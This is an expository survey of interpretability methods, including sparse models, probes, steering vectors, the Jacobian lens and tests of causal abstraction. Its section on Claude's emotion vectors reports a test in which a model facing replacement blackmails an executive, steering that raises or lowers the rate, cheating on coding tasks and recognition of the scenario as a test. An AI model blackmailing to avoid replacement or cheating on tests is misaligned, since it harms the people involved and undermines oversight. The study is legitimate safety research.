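Researchers can also trace circuits through a model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did in 2026. This avoids the risk that a transcoder computes something different from the model. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on their measures, even after the researchers ignored the neurons' weak activations.

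Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons, so the difference between the two may be smaller than it seemed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) searched 13 open transcoders for features whose input and output directions both matched those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In late layers, such features produced more than half of the activations. They also reappeared in different training runs and accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model.

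When two directions have a similarity of 0.7, about half of each one's squared length is perpendicular to the other, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close. So in late layers, graphs made from neurons and graphs made from transcoder features will often contain roughly the same parts.

### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simpler from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron had only a few connections, which limited how widely the model could spread a concept across neurons.

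Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a model closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another neuron's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

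A second circuit counts brackets to determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and then applies a threshold. A very long list should therefore dilute the average until the model no longer detects that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues found that this happened, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Researchers would have had little reason to test for it without knowing the circuit.

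The sparse models that contain these circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. If the total number of parameters stays the same, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at prediction. Larger models give a better trade-off, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. More complicated tasks also had messier circuits, with concepts still spread over several nodes.

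Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the best ordinary ones, so they also tried using sparse models to interpret ordinary models. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary four-layer model, and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect.

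Later research examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could individually explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition is a way of looking for simple parts in a trained model's weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed a version of it in early 2025, and three of them published a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, later that year. According to Gao and colleagues, both methods split the weights into a sum of simple components, with the aim that as few as possible matter on any one input.

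In the simplest case, the components of a weight matrix $W$ each read one direction and write to one other:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Component $c$ multiplies $u_c$ by the amount of $v_c$ in its input and adds the result to the output. The components therefore describe what the network's weights do, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describe what the network represents. Attention also uses weight matrices, so the method can cover the computation of attention patterns, which attribution graphs hold fixed.

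*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices of a small, four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method had room for 38,912 components but used only about 10,000, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in a text. Someone could study all of the roughly 10,000 components, but 205 interacting components are still a lot to follow for a single word.

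The method may also help determine where one circuit ends and another begins, which the usual definition of a circuit leaves open. The boundary depends on which prompts researchers choose when they study a whole task, and on how much they prune when they use an attribution graph. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues produced graphs of 27 to 236 nodes, and the smallest still explained more than half of the behaviour by their measure.

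Circuits have clearer boundaries in sparse models, but they are still connected to the rest of the network. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task. A weight can also belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, just as one addition feature helps with both sums and citations.

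Parameter decomposition finds its components without starting from a task, so their boundaries don't depend on which behaviour a researcher chose to explain. But it doesn't show which components belong together. To call a group of them "the circuit for addition", a researcher still has to decide whether predicting the year of a journal counts as addition.

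## Representations read without tracing the mechanism

Researchers can also study what a network's internal states represent without tracing the circuits that produce them. If a single activation reliably stood for danger, an inspector could use it to check whether a model had recognised a request as dangerous, without knowing every connection behind that recognition.

Weather forecasters track fronts rather than molecules, and a front behaves much the same whichever molecules compose it. Similarly, a language model might detect danger in a question about painkillers through one set of neurons and in a question about explosives through another, then refuse both because of a shared "danger" state. The rule that danger leads to refusal would then hold only at the level of representations, and someone who traced the two circuits separately could miss it. Andy Zou and colleagues defended this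 top-down approach of studying representations rather than circuits in *Representation Engineering* (2023), and Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since used a similar argument against mechanistic research as a whole.

The drawback is that researchers can't predict when a rule found this way will fail. If they don't know how the network arrives at its "danger" state, they can't say which dangerous requests will fail to produce it.

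### Decodable, used and reportable

Three claims about a property are easy to confuse. A property is *decodable* if an observer can predict it from the network's activations. The network *uses* the property if changing the activations that carry it changes the output accordingly. The property is *reportable* if the network can output a description of it when prompted.

A small transformer called Othello-GPT shows the difference. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own discs flips the trapped discs to their own colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly state the colour of any disc. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million lists of random legal moves without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 times.

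The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes trained on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights.

To test whether the network used the board state read by the probes, the researchers altered its activations until the probes indicated a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors was 2.68 before the intervention and 0.12 after it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorised.

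But Othello-GPT can't output the board, because its vocabulary contains only moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues retrained similar networks to output the board. The boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. This suggests that the networks mainly represent what matters for the next move, rather than the full board.

### What a good probe proves

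The simplest probe takes a reading along one direction and turns it into a probability:

$$p(\text{property}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and training the probe sets the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. If the reading $w\cdot h$ is 2 and $b$ is −1, the probability is 0.73.

A probe can fail because researchers trained it to detect the wrong property. Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20 per cent of Othello squares wrong when trained to tell black from white. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead trained linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes were almost perfect. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next, so no single fixed direction could represent "black" on every move.

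A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be number 17. No language model represents these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word gets which label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

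A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer both identified parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with about 97 per cent accuracy. On random labels, the linear probe reached 71 per cent and the larger one 93, so their selectivities (the difference between the two accuracies) were about 26 and 4.5 points. The larger probe's success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents, since that probe did nearly as well on labels ELMo had never encountered.

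Even a selective probe may be useless outside the data it was trained on. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that would indicate a character's emotion at every moment, whether or not the character expressed it. Their probe chose among 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues in which the character was hiding the emotion, it was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

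### Directions from contrasting prompts

Researchers can find a direction without training a probe, by comparing prompts that differ in one respect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour, with the behaviour expressed in one and suppressed in the other, and calculates

$$\bar\delta=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left[h(x_p^{+})-h(x_p^{-})\right],\qquad v=\frac{\bar\delta}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert}$$

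If three pairs differ by (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), the average difference is (2, 0). The second number varied from pair to pair and cancelled out. Anything that all the pairs share remains in the average, including accidental differences such as one side always being longer. To steer the model, researchers add or subtract a multiple of the average difference, $v$, from its activations.

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A user describes a trait such as sycophancy in plain language. A language model then writes instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions to ask under both sets of instructions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) applied this method to 50 behaviours, using five instructions of each kind and 20 questions to produce 200 examples per behaviour.

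Chen and colleagues studied evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up in two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a trait's vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The reading along that vector at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, also correlated with how strongly the response would show the trait (0.75 to 0.83). Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts that plainly encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, so the reading would be less reliable for detecting subtle changes.

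The name of a direction can also be misleading. When *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) added one direction to a model playing an evil character, the model's evilness score rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The same direction left the ordinary assistant at about 1, the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to amplify whichever character is active, but someone who tested only the evil character would have called it "evil".

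Steering may also simply damage the model. *Persona Matters* (2026) tested personality directions on school-type questions and found that many of them lowered the quality of a model's answers whether they were added or subtracted. The evidence for a direction's meaning is therefore better if adding and subtracting it have opposite effects.

### Desperation and calm in Claude

Several of the directions in the emotion study pass this test. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with characters who felt that emotion. To find each direction, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

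The resulting vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one message, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, raised the "terrified" reading in later layers.

The researchers next had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and ranked the activities by Elo score. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to rank lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time over one that previously had the same score. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's readings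 and the Elo scores was a good predictor of the effect of steering with that emotion's vector.

The most striking results came from a test in which the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In one version, an early snapshot of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs. The researchers then added or subtracted vectors at 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations:

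| Change | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

On coding tasks that could not be done honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the "desperate" representation was strongly suppressed and about 70 per cent of the time when it was strongly added. In one case the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a reader of the transcript would have had no warning.

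These experiments show that the model uses the representations, but not which later components respond to them. As a result, researchers can't always predict a representation's effect from its name. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. Adding a little anger increased it, but adding a lot reduced it, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair and so could no longer threaten to reveal it.

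The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, including a user's or a fictional character's, so a high reading does not measure Claude's mood. The study found no emotional state that belongs to the assistant and persists throughout a conversation. Stanford's Luo Lab describes the goal of such research as explaining a model in "concepts we humans can make sense of". The emotion vectors partly meet that goal, but their familiar names also make it easy to read too much into them.

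### The words a model is ready to say

With these methods, researchers choose which concepts to look for. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It instead gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer, which represents a readiness to output that token, now or later.

To build the lens, they measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position in the text and all later ones. For small changes, a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes the effect. They averaged this table over positions and 1,000 prompts:

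$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change and $t'$ is that position or a later one. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn a final state into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because an activation may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to one context. An older method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same format as the final one. It becomes less reliable in earlier layers.

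Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also tried this kind of swap on 50 similar prompts, using a random replacement for the unspoken step. The answer matched the replacement 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

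Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model apparently used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, "8".

The *J-space* is the set of states formed by adding up a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the sums might include every possible state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of its variation.

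That small part strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They had separately recorded the model's full representation of each item and split it into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the inside parts of two items put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the outside parts were swapped.

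The connection between these directions and reporting is partly built in, because the lens measures effects on output words. Silent reasoning also depends on them, which is more surprising. At the heaviest setting, deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, even though the researchers kept the directions for words the model was about to say. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly fell.

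### Information the model uses but doesn't report from

In one experiment, the model was given a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Asked for the language of the passage, the model answered "French", and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in more than one form, and used a different form to write the continuation than to answer the questions.

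A second experiment used text with lines of about equal length. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place as it continued the text, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks. Asking a model what it is doing can therefore convert information into a form the model can report.

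The lens can also reveal what a model doesn't mention. In the blackmail test, it showed "fake" and "fictional" while the finished Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails. The model blackmailed in none of 180 runs. After the researchers deleted the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and called the scenario a test in 3 per cent of them, down from 71 per cent. It still declined in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

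Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch dangerous plans. A model might carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without using the J-space, as it does with line-breaking, and they can't predict in general which tasks will use it. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter it. The lens gives almost no readable results in the first third of the layers, either because nothing reportable is there or because the method can't detect it. Some readings in later layers make no sense.

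The lens may also mislabel some concepts. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked particularly poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "seven" may differ from the direction for saying "seven".

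The word "workspace" in the study's title comes from a theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

### Descriptions in whole sentences

The J-lens lists words but doesn't show how they are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could come from a story in which the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog. Several newer tools describe an activation in sentences. One kind patches the activation into a prompt for the model to explain. Another trains a language model to answer questions about activations. A third, the natural-language autoencoder, has one model describe the activation in text and another reconstruct it from the text alone. Gurnee and colleagues consider these tools more expressive than their lens, but think they take more compute and are more likely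 to produce made-up descriptions.

Reconstructing the activation tests the description, because a vague or irrelevant one would make an accurate reconstruction impossible. But a good overall score doesn't show that every statement in the description is true. If the text says "a worried nurse in Dallas" and the reconstruction is just as good without "worried", the reconstruction is no evidence that the activation represents worry.

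The more basic risk is that the describing model works out the answer from its own knowledge. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that describers could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the other model's activations. If an activation reveals that a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower, for example, the describer can add "Paris" even if the model under study never learned where the tower is. A fairer test is to train a secret into a model, then have the describer look for it in activations from prompts that don't reveal it.

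### Whether different models converge

These tools would be more useful if different networks came to represent the world in the same way, because a concept identified in one could help researchers read another. Minyoung Huh and colleagues predicted this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that images and text are both traces of one underlying reality, and that networks have fewer good ways to represent it as they grow and are trained on more tasks.

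Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because their axes have nothing to do with each other. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues gave images to one model and the matching captions to another, found each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each, and measured the overlap:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}$$

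$N_k^{A}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model A. If three of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a beach have captions that are among the ten nearest to the beach's caption, that item scores 0.3. Better language models aligned better with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16. With roughly 1,000 pairs and ten neighbours, chance would give 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance, but most neighbours still differ.

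Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) reported stronger evidence for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Different models produce different lists of numbers for the same passage, and the researchers learned to translate between these lists without any examples of the same passage from both models. For some pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct result. This would be very unlikely to succeed unless both models arranged passages in much the same way. However, all these models learned from human text, so the similarity may reflect the habits of human writing rather than an accurate picture of reality.

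*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Common similarity scores tend to rise as networks become wider or deeper, even when the match is no closer. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairs and calculated what score chance would produce. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the data. The networks still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

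Two models may therefore both place "spider" near "ant" while arranging their larger categories differently. Researchers could reasonably use a concept found in one model to guess where to look in another, but they would still have to intervene on the second model to test whether it uses the concept in the same way.

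## How to tell whether an explanation is true of the network

To claim that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers have to say which of its internal states correspond to which steps. Philosophers noticed decades ago that anyone who is free to choose these correspondences can find almost any algorithm in almost anything.

### A rock that runs every program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock's atoms are always moving, so its exact physical state differs at each of four successive seconds. Call these states 1, 2, 3 and 4. If "A" means "state 1 or state 3" and "B" means "state 2 or state 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the automaton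 does. A different grouping would match the rock to a different automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movements of the molecules in the wall behind him must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rules also cover states that did not occur. If the automaton has a third state, C, from which it always moves to A, then some state of the rock must correspond to C and lead to A, even if the rock never enters it. Putnam's grouping covers only the states the rock passed through. Chalmers acknowledged that this requirement is too weak on its own, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton that takes no input. So he also required the states of a complex computation to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

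### Swapping a partial sum

Interventions put a network into states it would not otherwise have entered, so researchers can use them to test Chalmers's first requirement directly. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal version of this test, called causal abstraction. By this test, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always lead to matching results.

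Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think that it first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$. They also think that a certain group of neurons carries $S$. They run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which gives 6, and then on 4, 5 and 9, where $S$ is 9. If they replace $S$ in the first run of the algorithm with 9, the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. They then copy the neurons' activations from the network's second run into its first. The output depends on what the neurons really carry:

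| What the neurons carry | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 |
| $a$ alone | 9 |
| $b+c$ | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

This is patching, with an algorithm that predicts the result of each swap. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A network may not keep $S$ in neurons of its own, so Geiger and colleagues later added an alignment map, $\phi$. This is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of the coordinates and translate the result back:

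$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{first}}),\,\phi(h_{\text{second}}))\big)$$

Researchers use gradient descent to find the $\phi$ that makes the outputs match most often. If $\phi$ is a rotation, each new coordinate is a direction in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated choices of $\phi$.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is empty if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Their theorem has five premises:

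1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are, because every text is a finite string.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about its input. This is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. This can fail in theory but seems to hold for real language models.
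4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Every algorithm for the task therefore matches the network perfectly under some alignment map, at least for swaps whose values come from actual inputs.

The addition example shows roughly why. Under the second premise, different inputs produce different activations, so a complicated enough $\phi$ can recover $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the activation, add the first two itself and put the answer in the coordinate for $S$. After the swap, that coordinate holds 9 and another holds $c=3$. The inverse map can map these values to an activation that leads to 12, and the third premise guarantees that such an activation exists. The same network would pass the test just as well for an algorithm that starts with $b+c$.

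Putnam's argument applies here too, because the mapping supplies the computation that the researcher claims to have found. This case is harder to dismiss than the rock, since the match survives interventions and so holds for some states that did not occur. But the mapping violates the spirit of Chalmers's second requirement, because the separate coordinates of a contorted $\phi$ need not correspond to anything separate in the network.

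The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of this kind. They used the task of choosing the right name, as in the GPT-2 circuit, and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. On Pythia models with random weights, a non-linear map reached 100 per cent accuracy. Maps also worked well on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, so the fifth premise is not needed in practice. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

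Non-linear maps also undermined a finding about where a network computes something. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to recognise when two pairs of items either both contained equal items or both contained unequal items. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three. The match to another algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every map, apparently because the maps were too small to do the necessary computation.

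### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, though these may also supply part of the solution themselves. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which is consistent with the map reading something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

The remedy also assumes that networks store the relevant variables along fixed directions. If a network stores one in another way, a linear map may miss it, leading researchers to reject a true explanation. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, can learn non-linear representations of the sequences they store. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that even a linear swap can mislead researchers, because it may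 change the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

A second remedy is to prefer simple explanations and to count the map as part of the explanation. A map that recovers three numbers and adds two of them is more complicated than one that reads off an existing sum, so it should be penalized more. This is a good principle because it accounts for the work the map does, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers who study probes faced the same problem, and control tasks were only one of several partial solutions. The shortest description also isn't always the clearest. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, compressing a file doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

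Testing the map on new inputs is more practical. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, evidently because it had learned about particular names rather than a general way to read the model. But maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers have to choose new inputs that differ in the right respect. They also have to assume that the network uses the same mechanism on both sets of inputs, because otherwise a true explanation of the first set would fail on the second.

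Each remedy is incomplete, but together they make a fairly demanding test. A linear map that works on unseen names in a trained network, but fails in a random one, would be decent evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

Other tests accept too many explanations, even for tiny networks. Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. One network was trained on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In that network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and on average a circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found that several could match the same network, and that one algorithm could match it in several places.

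Some of the readings probably differ very little. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false and at least 1 otherwise. The neuron computes OR if a high activation means "true", and the opposite of OR if it means "false", but the mechanism is the same. Readings that identify circuits made of different neurons differ more seriously.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, defines the problem precisely. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and measures its average error:

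$$L(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

A question $q$ might be what the network would output if one neuron were switched off. The true answer for the network is $q(\mathfrak C)$, the answer derived from the explanation is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the difference between them. The distribution $\mu$ represents which questions the researchers care about. The explanation is *identifiable* if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

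Suppose a network has two components, $p$ and $r$, that each compute the right answer, 0 or 1, and the network outputs the larger of the two values. Each component reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is off, so by that test alone either one is a perfect circuit. The two circuits are also equally simple. But if the right answer is 0 and a researcher forces $p$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only $r$ matters. Forcing $r$ to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only $p$ matters.

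The richer questions lead to a better explanation: the network has two copies of the mechanism. Both circuits were real, and the mistake was to call either one the only mechanism. GPT-2's backup heads are an example of similar redundancy in a real model. But redundancy can't account for every disagreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that incompatible algorithms can both score well even on interchange interventions, which are more informative than switching parts off.

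Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They argue that if sparse autoencoders of different sizes find coarser or finer features, this is a problem only for someone who assumes that one list of features must be right.

That argument is persuasive when explanations differ only in their level of detail, but much less so when two explanations fit every experiment so far and predict different results for one that nobody has run. A safety inspector would want to know which will hold on the next unusual prompt. A realist, who believes that the network implements one particular algorithm, also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives, and so has even more reason than a pluralist to worry about identifiability.

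### A dead salmon and a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests produce about 50.

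The follow-up repeats the demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They found some, as expected, but a standard correction for the number of tests would remove them.

A probe trained on a randomly initialized BERT also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is a harder problem because the probe's success is real, but it isn't evidence of anything BERT learned. The information comes from the words themselves, since a probe can learn that "awful" usually appears in bad reviews. The same is true of the readable features that sparse autoencoders find in random transformers.

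Researchers should therefore compare a trained network with random networks rather than with chance. Suppose a probe scores 80 per cent on a trained network. Researchers can make 20 copies with random weights and run the whole analysis on each. If none reaches 80 per cent, the trained network ranks first of 21, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. They should also report the gap between the scores, because 80 per cent is unimpressive if the random copies average 78. Sutter and colleagues' most powerful maps would fail this test, because they score 100 per cent even on random networks, and no trained network can beat that.

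Besides randomising the whole network, researchers can randomise a single block to see whether a finding depends on what that block learned, compare the network with an earlier stage of its own training, or shuffle the labels. But a control can only rule out the alternative it represents. Random networks don't help to choose between two algorithms that only a trained network could carry out, as in the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

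### How hard it is to find a circuit

Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit because their networks were tiny. A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible subsets of neurons, or about $10^{90}$, so larger networks require a search that doesn't check every subset. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how efficient such a search can be in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025).

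Finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve this problem in every case with a running time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Many related problems are also hard to approximate, even with methods that may occasionally give a wrong answer.

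Some questions about all possible inputs are harder to answer than questions about one input. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but to check a claim about every input, they have to rule out any input on which the circuit fails. This difference helps explain why a circuit can look faithful on the examples used to find it and then fail on others.

An easier aim is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but it may also contain neurons it doesn't need. To find one, researchers can list the neurons in any order and remove half. If the circuit still works, they remove more, and if it breaks, they put some back, halving the search range each time. With 1,000 neurons, they need about ten tests to find a circuit that works but breaks if they remove the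 next neuron on the list. This identifies a neuron that controls whether the circuit works, but it doesn't show that the circuit is small.

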